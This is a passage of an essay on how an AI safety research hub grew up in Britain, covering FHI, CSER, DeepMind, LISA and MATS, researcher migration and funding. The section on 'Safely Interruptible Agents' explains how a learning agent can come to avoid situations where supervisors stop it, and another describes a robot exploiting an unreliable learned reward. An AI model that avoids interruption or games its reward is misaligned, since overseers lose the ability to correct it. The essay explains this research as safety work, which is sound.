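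Some people changed jobs. Michael Page left a career in law to become a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. He then advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before joining a think tank. A Harvard law student worked part time for GovAI and planned to join OpenAI after graduating. 80,000 Hours described both cases as successes of its careers advice in its December 2018 annual review. In *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, 80,000 Hours concedes that it took too much credit for such changes. A researcher at Open Philanthropy had put more detailed questions to some of the people involved, and estimated that the 2018 review had overstated the charity's effect by a factor of two. This casts doubt on how much the advice mattered, but not on whether people were moving between the hubs.

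80,000 Hours moved from Britain to California and back. Benjamin Todd recalled in an interview for 80,000 Hours that its first office was a balcony above the dining hall of an Oxford college. By 2016, when MacAskill announced a reorganisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, he described 80,000 Hours as "based in the Bay". At the end of 2018 it had the equivalent of 12.6 full-time staff and made moving to London one of its priorities for the following year. It stayed in Britain, and in April 2025 it left its parent charity and became two new British entities.

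The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) pulled back from California at about the same time. *CEA's 2019 annual review (appendix)* announced that CEA would close its Berkeley office to save money and time, and noted that more of its staff now worked in Britain. CEA also planned to move into a larger Oxford office with FHI. According to *CEA's 2019 annual review*, it held one large conference in San Francisco that year, with about 500 people, and one in London, with about 560.

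By 2019, Britain could compete with the Bay Area for organisations that were free to work in either place. This rests on only a few cases, and both charities had started in Oxford, so they had friends and colleagues to return to. Technical researchers had a stronger reason to go to California, which had more of the jobs, and the common language made moving there as easy as moving to Britain.

### What English made easier

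English helped in two ways. It was the language of the field, so anyone who wanted to take part had to know it, wherever they lived. It was also Britain's national language, which mattered only to people who lived there or wanted to.

Writing in blogs and forums instead of journals made good English more important. *The rationalist community's location problem* says that practically all rationalists speak English, because the relevant material is hard to read otherwise. Journal articles have a standard form and an editor, and readers can take months to reply. A forum post may be 8,000 words long and full of jokes and references to older posts, and most replies arrive within a few days. Someone who reads English easily but writes it slowly will often be too late to join the discussion. But someone fluent in English could take part as easily from Stockholm as from Oxford, so a common language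 can't explain why the hub formed in Britain.

People who already work in English also benefit from living in an English-speaking country. They can rent a flat, see a doctor and make friends without learning another language, and a partner has a better chance of finding work. The LessWrong post argues that a daily language barrier would be a serious drawback for a community that moved together, though it acknowledges that people can get by in Berlin with only English. FHI was able to recruit widely with these advantages. Bostrom and Sandberg are Swedish, Kulveit is Czech, and Vincent Müller, who organised several of the institute's AI conferences, is German.

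The national language probably mattered most in researchers' dealings with officials. Sandberg names eight FHI researchers who gave presentations to Parliament, and says that several junior ones were seconded to the government to advise on technology policy. People on secondment have to write briefings and argue in meetings in the department's language. A Czech or Swedish researcher with good English could do that in London, but would have needed a third language in Paris or Berlin. Dafoe could use English to address the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, but that was a single appearance. English would also have been enough in Canberra, and for most purposes in Ottawa.

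### Where AI researchers said they would move

The best evidence on how researchers choose between countries comes from Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*. In autumn 2019 they wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 replied. They asked respondents to pick from a list any country they had more than a 25% chance of moving to for work or study within three years. They also asked where respondents lived and where they had taken their first degree, which is a fair guide to nationality.

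| Country | Respondents with a first degree from there | Respondents living there | Share of non-residents who might move there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 115 | 209 | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 54 | 35% |
| Canada | 14 | 22 | 28% |
| Switzerland | 7 or fewer | 22 | 25% |
| France | 20 | 25 | 16% |
| Australia | 7 or fewer | 5 | 6% |
| Germany | 21 | 6 or fewer | not on the list of answers |

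Britain came second to the United States, and more than twice as many respondents lived in Britain as had taken a first degree there. Britain also appealed broadly. When Zwetsloot and colleagues grouped people by the country of their first degree, between 23% and 71% of each group thought they might move to Britain, while France attracted mainly Europeans. They left Germany off their list of countries, which they based on earlier studies of where AI researchers go, but respondents could type in other countries. Figures on where people lived suggest that Germany was losing researchers. 21 respondents had studied there, about as many as in Britain, but at most six respondents of any nationality lived there. These numbers are small, and about 70 people did not give this information.

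A shared language does not explain the ranking well. Australia comes far below France and Switzerland, and slightly below Singapore, at 8%. Canada is only just ahead of Switzerland. Asked what mattered in deciding where to move, 91% of respondents chose professional opportunities and 79% chose lifestyle and culture. Language was not among the options, though some people may have counted it as part of culture. The results fit the view that researchers go where there are good jobs and colleagues, with English as a bonus.

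American visa problems also helped Britain compete with California. Nearly 70% of respondents living in the United States said that visa and immigration problems seriously hampered AI research there, against 44% in Britain. For a researcher who couldn't get into the United States, London offered many of the same advantages in the same language. But only 29% of those in Canada complained about visas, so Canada would have been the easier English-speaking country to enter. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that people may complain less where fewer employers want to hire foreigners.

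This evidence is limited because the respondents were stating intentions, and most machine learning researchers do not work on catastrophic risk. GovAI, then still part of FHI, ran the survey, and Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that people with a low opinion of Britain or the United States may have been less willing to answer universities there. Of those contacted, 17% replied, though they closely resembled a sample of non-respondents in most respects, including where they had studied and worked.

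### Why Australia formed no hub

Besides the language, Australia had universities that were strong in the kind of ethics that effective altruists use, and an active branch of the movement. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism supported conferences run by local volunteers in Sydney, Boston and Stockholm. Australia had also produced some of the movement's most important people. Singer and Ord come from Melbourne, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, studied in Canberra.

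All three made much of their careers elsewhere, and the shared language made that easier. An Australian graduate in 2010 who wanted to work on existential risk could find an institute for it in Oxford and nothing similar at home. Moving there required a visa but not a new language. English helped Australians strengthen the British hub, but it would have helped British graduates move to Sydney in the same way if Bostrom had set up his institute there.

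Distance was probably a disadvantage for Australia as well. Oxford is close enough to Berkeley for a week's visit, and their waking hours partly overlap, while Sydney is a day's journey from Britain. Canada can't have had that problem, and in 2020 a MIRI employee named the Toronto area as one of the places the institute might move to.

That discussion also shows how hard it is to move an established hub. *The rationalist community's location problem* appeared during the pandemic, when many Berkeley rationalists had already left their homes and could work from anywhere. It listed Australia, Canada, London and Oxford among the possible destinations. One commenter replied that any new hub would have to be in the United States, because most people would not change countries. Another thought that nobody could relocate a cultural centre on purpose. The community stayed in Berkeley, so Britain never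 received a mass migration of Californians and its hub had to find most of its own recruits.

Groups on the European continent worked in English too. Kulveit's research group in Prague works in English and has remained small, with five people. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation moved from Berlin to London, partly to make hiring and keeping staff easier. Neither case suggests that continental groups lacked the English to take part. Staff and collaborators were harder to find outside the existing hubs. These hubs continued to attract people after 2023. *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home*, a personal essay by someone in effective altruism, lists London, Oxford, the Bay Area and Washington as the places where people feel they ought to live. All of them are in English-speaking countries, but none is in Australia or Canada.

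A hub with close ties to Berkeley probably had to work in English, but much of northern Europe could do that. Having English as the national language helped Britain's hub grow, because it made the hub easier to join and gave foreign researchers a way into government. This advantage increased with the number of jobs. It is harder to say whether the ties to Berkeley were necessary. FHI opened before the blog and before Berkeley had a rationalist community, so it didn't need those ties to start. Without them, though, it would have lacked some of its closest collaborators during the years when few academics took the subject seriously.

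### A permanent base in London

Until 2023 the hubs were connected mostly through websites, conferences and personal friendships. Two organisations have since added a building and a regular flow of people. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened its shared office in September 2023 for individual researchers and small groups that would otherwise work alone. Its first tenants included Apollo Research, the start-up Leap Labs, and ARENA and BlueDot Impact, which train newcomers. Long-term residents pay according to their circumstances, and LISA provides desks and meals and helps with visas and accommodation.

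Berkeley already had shared workplaces for AI safety when LISA was announced. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who announced it, put it in the same class as two of them, Constellation and FAR Labs. They planned to strengthen links with both and with Russell's centre at the university. They also named Trajan House, the Oxford building where FHI spent its last years, as a British partner. Russell was among LISA's early speakers, along with Adam Gleave, who runs the organisation behind FAR Labs, and two researchers from DeepMind. Fox and colleagues expected many members to be visitors, often from the United States, who needed a place to work in London for a short time.

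The strongest link is the training programme MATS. Two of LISA's six team members, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, also ran MATS. Newcomers on the main MATS programme spent about ten weeks in Berkeley on a research project, and some then won an extension of several months to continue it at LISA. According to Fox and colleagues, MATS brought regular groups to London largely because immigration rules there were easier than in the United States. The programme could recruit people from around the world, introduce them to Californian researchers and then let them continue working in a city where they could get a visa.

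Clay's fellowship profiles do not show how many MATS participants now work in London. Fox and colleagues admitted that many strong participants finished without finding a job in AI safety because there were far fewer posts than good candidates. A desk at LISA could keep such people in the field, and in London, until an employer could hire them. For most of the hub's history, DeepMind had more technical AI safety posts than any other London employer.

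## What did DeepMind's presence in London add?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, and then use it on problems such as disease and climate change. The British hub started before DeepMind, as FHI had already been open for five years and was turning to AI. But DeepMind may be why a hub made up mostly of philosophers and policy researchers gained a technical side.

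### Why DeepMind was in London

DeepMind's founders were already in London when they started the company. Hassabis, a north Londoner, had designed video games and run his own studio before he began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL) in 2005. He met Legg, a New Zealander, at UCL, and had known Suleyman since his schooldays. They set it up in an attic on Russell Square, across the road from the university.

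At a public event in 2026, Hassabis explained why he based DeepMind in London. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main reason was talent, which American companies were overlooking. He expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. He also said he felt like an underdog and wanted to show what Britain could do.

He was describing a success in hindsight, but other evidence supports him. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine profile that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that many early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were paying less attention. Still, overlooked talent and a lack of competitors would also have been reasons to start in Paris or Zurich. London's advantage over those cities was that Hassabis lived there and wanted to stay.

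Much of DeepMind's early money came from America. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines that surpass humans. MIRI ran it under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, and the billionaire investor Peter Thiel funded it. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the talk was a pretext for a minute with Thiel. DeepMind went on to raise £2m, including £1.4m from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, was another early investor. Hassabis declined to speak to Hodson, who does not describe the conversation with Thiel, so the story is one reporter's reconstruction. If it is right, DeepMind owed its first large investment partly to the Californian circle that FHI had been talking to for years, and its presence in London was partly connected to the ties to Berkeley.

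Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600m. Hodson writes that Hassabis had always insisted on London, though a move to California would have been an obvious next step. He could insist because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by making games. Founders who needed the money more might have had to move. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would remain a separate organisation inside Google.

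### What the founders already believed

Legg had worried about superintelligence before DeepMind existed. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ended with a discussion of the dangers of superintelligent machines. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

There is less early evidence that Hassabis worried about AI's dangers. His talk at the Singularity Summit was about what neuroscience could teach people who wanted to build AGI. Thiel, whom he hoped to impress, had told the same conference a year earlier that he feared the great leap in machine intelligence would come too slowly. As an ambitious founder, Hassabis had good reason to attend whether or not he was afraid of the technology.

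Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, defended the founders' sincerity in an early 2025 hiring notice, responding to the charge that AI companies fund safety research to improve their image. He said that in 2010 the field consisted of little more than MIRI and FHI, and that a visible interest in it hurt a founder's prospects. The dates support him, though he was recruiting at the time. His claim about prospects is harder to accept, because Hassabis went looking for his largest early investor at a conference run by MIRI.

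One of Hodson's sources said that DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind. The agreement would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board, and another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Few start-ups bargain for such a clause, but it also helped the founders keep control of their company, so concern about safety may not have been their only motive. We don't know how well the agreement would have held. DeepMind set up a different panel to oversee its health business, and one member resigned in 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was window-dressing. The panel's chair disagreed. A year later Google absorbed the health business at short notice.

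The founders probably took the risk seriously, and Legg is the clearest case. Their concern took time to affect hiring. DeepMind started its AGI safety team in 2016, six years after the company was founded and two years after Google bought it.

### Joint work with Oxford

Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, two months after DeepMind was officially founded. FHI's researchers worried about machines that pursue goals, and DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and gradually learns to favour those that earned the most. These programs were the closest existing thing to the machines in Bostrom's theory.

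Five years later the contact led to a paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind in London and Armstrong. It dealt with the off-switch problem, which Armstrong had been working on at FHI since 2010. They studied what happens when people repeatedly stop a program that is still learning. The interruptions become part of its experience, so it may learn to avoid the situations in which they occur.

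Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for taking a parcel to the far bay and 6 points for taking it to the near one. The far route crosses a forklift route, and on half the robot's trips a supervisor stops it there, so it earns nothing. If the robot learns from its average reward, it values the far route at 5 points and switches to the near bay. The supervisor meant to prevent collisions but accidentally taught the robot to avoid the route where it gets interrupted.

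The solution is for the robot to value each step by the best action it could take next, whatever it ends up doing. At the halfway point the best action is to carry on, which is worth 10, so the far route keeps its value of 10 however often the supervisor steps in. The robot therefore keeps choosing that route and keeps stopping when the supervisor steps in. Ignoring any discount for delayed rewards, the robot moves Q(s, a), its estimate of the value of action a in situation s, towards r + max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it has just received and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any action in the next situation, s′.

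A standard method called Q-learning already works this way, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that it is safely interruptible. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the program actually took next, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small change fixes this. The proofs assume that the program keeps trying every action in every situation, which a real robot couldn't do.

The paper got far more attention than a result this technical usually does. It appeared in June 2016, three months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) presented the work as a partnership between the university and DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016) reported that more than 100 media articles mentioned the research, and that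 Hassabis and Legg both pinned tweets about it. At about the same time, the institute and DeepMind began holding monthly seminars for their safety researchers.

People also moved from Oxford to DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Jan Leike, a German computer scientist, for a new centre on AI strategy. By the time of Wiblin and Harris's interview with him, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), he had joined DeepMind's technical safety team in London but was still a research associate at FHI. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at a discussion of AI safety in Oxford that January. By the time of the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he led one of the three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group.

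FHI may only have shortened Leike's route to DeepMind. His doctorate was about AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, had supervised Leike in Canberra and, some years earlier, Legg in Switzerland. Leike might well have reached DeepMind through them without FHI. He left London for OpenAI after four years at DeepMind, as Filan (2023) notes in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. At OpenAI he helped lead a team that hoped to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI in four years.

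Others also moved from Oxford to DeepMind. Dafoe, who had built FHI's governance programme, was among the four leaders of DeepMind's AGI safety team by 2024. In 2017, Sebastian Farquhar wrote a report on existential risk and diplomacy for the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He is now a senior member of the same DeepMind team. DeepMind gave FHI limited direct help, but it gave people who had entered the field through Oxford somewhere else to work in Britain.

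### Salaries, computing power and credibility

FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. DeepMind spent £200m on staff in 2017, about 15 times FHI's record grant in 2018. Only a tiny part of this spending went on safety, but it could still pay for researchers whom a philosophy faculty would have struggled to appoint.

In the 2025 notice, Shah wrote that after skimming a list of Open Philanthropy's grants, he wasn't sure whether the foundation had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on its safety team. He left out the foundation's two largest AI grants, $55m for a policy centre in Washington and $30m for OpenAI, because neither seemed to him to pay for technical safety research. His estimate was rough, and he had an obvious interest in the answer, but it suggests that Google was one of the largest funders of this work in the world.

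Computing power made some kinds of experiment possible. In 2017 Leike and Legg worked with Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI on teaching a program a goal that is hard to write down. Their best-known example was a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict those choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to maximise a reward based on the predictions.

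Leike described a weakness of the method to Wiblin and Harris. If the person stops giving feedback while the robot is still learning, the robot starts to move in ways that the second program wasn't trained to score. That program still gives confident scores, but they are no longer reliable, and the robot learns strange movements that score well. AI companies later used descendants of this method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT.

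University researchers could do smaller experiments of this kind. In the same year, FHI's staff published work in which a person watched a learning program and blocked its disastrous actions. By 2025, Shah thought a modest percentage increase in the staff of DeepMind's safety team would be worth about ten times as much as the same increase in its computing power. Access to the most advanced models is harder to replace, since outsiders can rarely examine them in the same detail.

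The hub also gained credibility with machine learning researchers, many of whom doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Sandberg says that FHI's staff began to attend and publish at AI conferences partly to answer these doubts. A joint paper with DeepMind, the makers of AlphaGo, was a good answer. Another came from Berkeley, where Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, was making a similar case.

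Working inside a company had drawbacks. Some researchers complained to Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval to submit a paper, which he attributes partly to a fear of alarming the public about AGI. That fear made DeepMind an awkward place to study catastrophic risks. Even Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he disliked the term "AI safety" because it implied that other AI research was unsafe.

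The team has also helped researchers outside the company. In the year before the 2025 notice, about ten of its members supervised some 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) count more than 70 pieces of outside work that the team advised on over two years. Former members now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AISI, so some of the people DeepMind trained stayed in London after leaving.

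### From London to London and California

Most public information about DeepMind's safety team comes from its own job notices and progress reports. In 2022 DeepMind advertised posts on two safety teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. All the posts were in London, and foreign applicants had to be willing to move there. In August 2024 Google DeepMind said the combined team had 30 to 50 members, depending on who was counted. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by that point in 2024. If it was counted the same way throughout, it had between 16 and 26 members at the start of 2023.

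By early 2025 new recruits could work in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, and perhaps New York. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) recommended San Francisco or London and gave separate links for American and British applicants. In 2023 Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California, which probably explains part of the change.

None of these notices breaks the staff down by city. If half of the 2024 team was in London, that would be 15 to 25 people, at most half the number of AISI's technical posts on the 2025 list. Both the even split and the assumption that the team has stayed the same size are guesses. The notices are better evidence that the company's most important safety jobs no longer require living in Britain.

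### Laboratories without a hub

The British hub existed before DeepMind and would have survived without it, but with far fewer technical researchers. On the 2025 list, DeepMind has 30 of the 57 British posts at technical organisations that started before 2023. Without those 30, Britain's share of posts at these older technical organisations would fall from 16% to 8%. In non-technical work, Britain would lose only 10 of its 111 posts. These figures leave out anyone DeepMind drew to London who then worked elsewhere, so they may understate the company's importance.

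An industrial AI laboratory is not enough to create a safety research hub. Meta opened a large one in Paris in 2015, and several American companies did the same in Montreal, yet the 2025 list has no technical safety posts in France and only 10 in Canada. DeepMind's own hiring is stronger evidence. Its careers page lists offices in Paris, Montreal, Toronto and Zurich as well as in London and the Bay Area, but none of the first four appeared in the safety team's notices. DeepMind put AI researchers in all these places, under the same leaders and with the same money, but hired for safety in London and later in the United States.

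DeepMind's safety team may have started in London, rather than in Paris or Montreal, for three reasons. London was the headquarters, and a new kind of team is more likely to begin near the people who can approve it than in a branch, which does the research its managers assign. FHI and its recruits were an hour away. Legg and Hassabis also already took the risk from AI seriously.

The founders' views look like the most important of these factors. OpenAI and Anthropic also had founders who worried about advanced AI, and both had safety researchers from early on. Meta ran its AI research from its California headquarters but had no comparable team, so being near the top of a company isn't enough to produce one. These are only a few companies, and their founders knew one another, so the pattern is suggestive at best. FHI's influence is harder to isolate because DeepMind's safety team began in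 the same year as the joint paper. By then FHI could supply both research problems and people to work on them.

The technical side of the British hub depended on two largely unrelated things, the DeepMind founders' fear of what they were building and Hassabis's attachment to London. The founders' fear explains why DeepMind had a safety team. But if Hassabis had agreed to move to Mountain View in 2014, he and Legg would have taken that concern with them, and the team would presumably have started there.

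### OpenAI and Anthropic arrive

DeepMind's American rivals have since expanded in the same part of London. TechRound, a news site for start-ups, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI named London its largest research hub outside the United States. In April OpenAI opened its first permanent office in the city, at King's Cross, with room for 544 people. That month Anthropic expanded its nearby offices from 200 places to 800.

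TechRound attributes these decisions to a time zone shared with European clients, the largest pool of research talent outside the United States and salaries well below those in San Francisco. It adds that a British office puts a company close to the European market without full exposure to EU regulation. These explanations are TechRound's own, and the only company whose reasons it cites is Runway, an American maker of video-generating AI that also chose London. Runway's co-founder mentioned European clients and research talent. MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* reports that a British minister took the OpenAI office as proof of the country's leadership in AI, though ministers tend to describe new offices this way.

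Hassabis believes that DeepMind's success showed American companies what London could offer. That is plausible, since the talent they want includes people who have worked for him. These offices could only add to the hub, which was already more than 20 years old by 2026. Talent and access to Europe are reasons to open any AI office, whether or not it does safety research, and neither company's figures include how many of the new staff will work on safety. But the offices have space for 1,344 people in total. If one in thirty worked on safety, that would be about 45 researchers, more than DeepMind's safety team is likely to have in London.

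## Did donors choose Britain, or follow people already there?

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who invested early in DeepMind, gave the first money to CSER, Cambridge's centre on existential risk. He is Estonian and could have funded such a centre at almost any university. So could Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, the American donors whose money later reached Oxford in larger amounts. Money may have created the hub if donors like these chose Britain. But if they looked for people already working on the problem and found them in Oxford and Cambridge, their money could do little more than support those people's work and let them hire.

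The table lists the main gifts to FHI and to the two Cambridge centres. Sandberg is the source for most of the FHI figures, and the donors and universities are the sources for the rest.

| Year | Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through his school at Oxford | FHI | £1.3m |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | FHI | £760,000 |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | FHI | £1.2m |
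| 2013 | Jaan Tallinn | CSER | Seed money, sum not stated |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, an insurer | FHI | £0.9m |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | FHI and CSER jointly | $1.5m |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Five smaller projects in Oxford and Cambridge | $0.56m |
| 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge, with three partner universities | £10m over ten years |
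| By 2017 | European Research Council | FHI | €2m |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | Up to £13.4m over three years |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | FHI's programmes for early-career researchers | $3.1m over two years |

FHI had little funding in its first decade. Sandberg estimates that between 2005 and 2016 it got 60% of its funding from the Martin School and about 20% each from Amlin and private donors. These shares fit the other sums without research grants, such as the European one for the project on human enhancement, so he seems to have left those out.

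### Small gifts that let a group exist

James Martin had studied physics at Oxford and made his money in information technology. In 2005 he gave the university more than £70m, which Ough describes as the largest gift it had ever received. A small part of it paid for FHI.

The first donor, Martin, did choose a British university, but he wanted Oxford to study the problems of the coming century in general, not AI safety in particular. Bostrom, already a postdoctoral fellow there, heard about the plan from a colleague and argued his case to the university's fundraising office, and perhaps to Martin himself over a dinner that FHI's staff liked to recall. If Bostrom had been working at another university, Martin would presumably have given Oxford the same £70m, and the university would have spent FHI's share on something else.

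FHI received £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, about £200,000 a year, with light conditions. Other institutes in Martin's school dealt with particular problems, while FHI's job was to look out for long-term ones that cut across them. The school did expect research that could change policy, and it was willing to pay for the outreach.

Other early funding gave FHI less freedom. Amlin came to FHI with a concern about insurance. Insurers around the world rely on a few mathematical models of catastrophes such as hurricanes, so an error in one model could hit many companies at once, much as shared mistakes about mortgages had hit banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI studied the problem for three years and produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg admits that the work was not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute.

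FHI probably would not have existed without Martin's gift. Amlin and the European Union both gave money to an institute that already existed, and private donors gave only £760,000 in about ten years. However, the size of Martin's gift suggests that any one of several hundred rich people could have replaced him if they had cared about the subject.

CSER had founders before it had long-term funding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, the idea came up in 2011, when Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher. They and the astronomer Martin Rees announced the centre in November 2012. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 forum post by an FHI manager, reports that it had neither premises nor long-term funding at that point.

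Tallinn's gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time. It also paid for part of the FHI manager's time, so he could run CSER while FHI hired part-time help to cover for him. Much of the work was fundraising. FHI and CSER applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", and the application had passed two rounds by the time of the post. Two more private donors then added to Tallinn's money, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER funding update*. Matt Wage, a member of 80,000 Hours, worked in finance and gave to the causes he judged most important. Victoria Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and had already worked with Cambridge's fundraisers.

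Tallinn gave to people he had come to know, wherever they worked. Fortune (2020) lists FHI and MIRI among the organisations he funded, and he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston. Two of these four organisations are British and two are American. According to Fortune, his investment in DeepMind first made him worry that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. If so, DeepMind indirectly helped AI safety research in Cambridge by prompting Tallinn's concern about the risk.

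### Larger gifts to groups already known

FHI's income grew sharply after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Musk praised the book and gave the Future of Life Institute $10m for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals from researchers anywhere. About 300 applied, asking for $105m in total, and it chose 37. Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000 because, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the good proposals asked for more money than was available.

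The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 awards totalling $6.7m. Six of them, worth $2.06m or 31% of the money, went to Oxford or Cambridge. But $1.5m of that was a single award to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy, which FHI and CSER would run together. Britain received 11% of the remaining money. The donors were backing Bostrom's institute far more than British computer science. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, received $125,000 to work towards a code of ethics for AI research, and two Cambridge researchers received $50,000 and $36,750.

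Outside experts reviewed the applications, but the field was so small that the same people could have ties to both funder and recipient. Tallinn had co-founded both the institute that gave the $1.5m and one of the two centres that shared it.

Location did matter to the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that mainly funds research at British universities. In 2015 it gave £10m for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of four new centres chosen in a competition, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering Intelligent Futures*. But the Trust could have funded a centre on any subject, and it funded one on AI because a group in Cambridge asked for it. CSER wrote the proposal, as its staff explained in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*. Tallinn's small private gift had paid for staff to look for grants, so it probably helped to bring in this much larger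 one within about two years.

A tenth of the Leverhulme money, about $1.5m over ten years, went to Russell's group in Berkeley, California. The group was one of the centre's three partners, along with Oxford and Imperial College London.

The European Research Council supports researchers across the European Union, and Britain was still a member when FHI won its grant of €2m. The project studied how to make decisions when the risks are radically uncertain, and whether there are better rules than avoiding anything that might be dangerous. Researchers in Paris or Berlin could have applied on the same terms. The council had no reason to favour Britain, and FHI won because it had a proposal and people to carry it out.

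### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Open Philanthropy publishes its reasons for many of its grants, so readers can check whether location was one of them. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives four arguments for the £1.6m grant. Bostrom was an unusually original thinker, and his book was the best analysis of the risks so far. His colleagues had broad interests, philosophical skill and values close to those of effective altruism. FHI worked with DeepMind on technical problems. It could also use the money at once. Open Philanthropy added that it knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on the strategic questions that AI raises.

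Britain isn't part of any of these arguments. The closest is FHI's work with DeepMind, which Open Philanthropy valued because it considered DeepMind a leading AI developer. FHI was an hour from London, so it could hold monthly seminars with DeepMind more easily than an institute in New Jersey could. This proximity helped only because both organisations already existed.

Open Philanthropy also thought that much of FHI's best work was Bostrom's own, that his salary was already covered, and that he gave junior researchers little guidance. It therefore expected extra money to achieve less as the total grew. It considered FHI weak in machine learning, with little experience of policy work, though it expected new staff to help.

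Most of the grant, £1m, went into the reserves of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI was spending about £1m a year and had £327,000 in unrestricted funds, enough for about four months. Academic grants arrive in large blocks at unpredictable times, so FHI had often been unable to offer a job until it heard whether a grant application had succeeded, or to promise work to someone whose grant was ending. With a year's money in the bank it could do both, and it expected to hire talented people more flexibly as a result.

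The 2018 award was eight times as large. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a package of up to £13,428,434 for work on AI, biosecurity and what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of which long-term questions matter most. The biggest parts were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, the biosecurity team and Dafoe's AI governance team. Open Philanthropy committed $12.3m, about 70% of the total at that year's exchange rate, and made the rest depend on whether FHI could hire successfully. FHI never spent a large part of the money because the faculty restricted its hiring.

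Nick Beckstead, the Rutgers philosopher who had worked at FHI, investigated both grants. He knew the institute far better than most donors know the places they fund, and he had reasons to think well of his former colleagues. Open Philanthropy's list of FHI's faults suggests that he looked at the grant critically, but a grant-maker with a background in computer science might have looked elsewhere first. The movement that grew up around Oxford had helped to supply both the applicants and the person who assessed them.

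These later gifts expanded work already under way in Britain. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI, for biosecurity in 2016, the institute was 11 years old and the Cambridge centre was four. The expansion was large, especially in AI governance, where the 2017 grant paid for part of Dafoe's team, which later became GovAI. Without American money, the British hub would probably have remained a couple of small university centres and DeepMind's safety team.

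### The same donors in Berkeley and Montreal

Open Philanthropy's grants in Berkeley show that it was willing to help start research centres as well as expand them. In 2016 it promised $5,555,550 over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* says that Russell would not have announced a new centre without substantial extra money, and that no other funder seemed likely to provide it soon.

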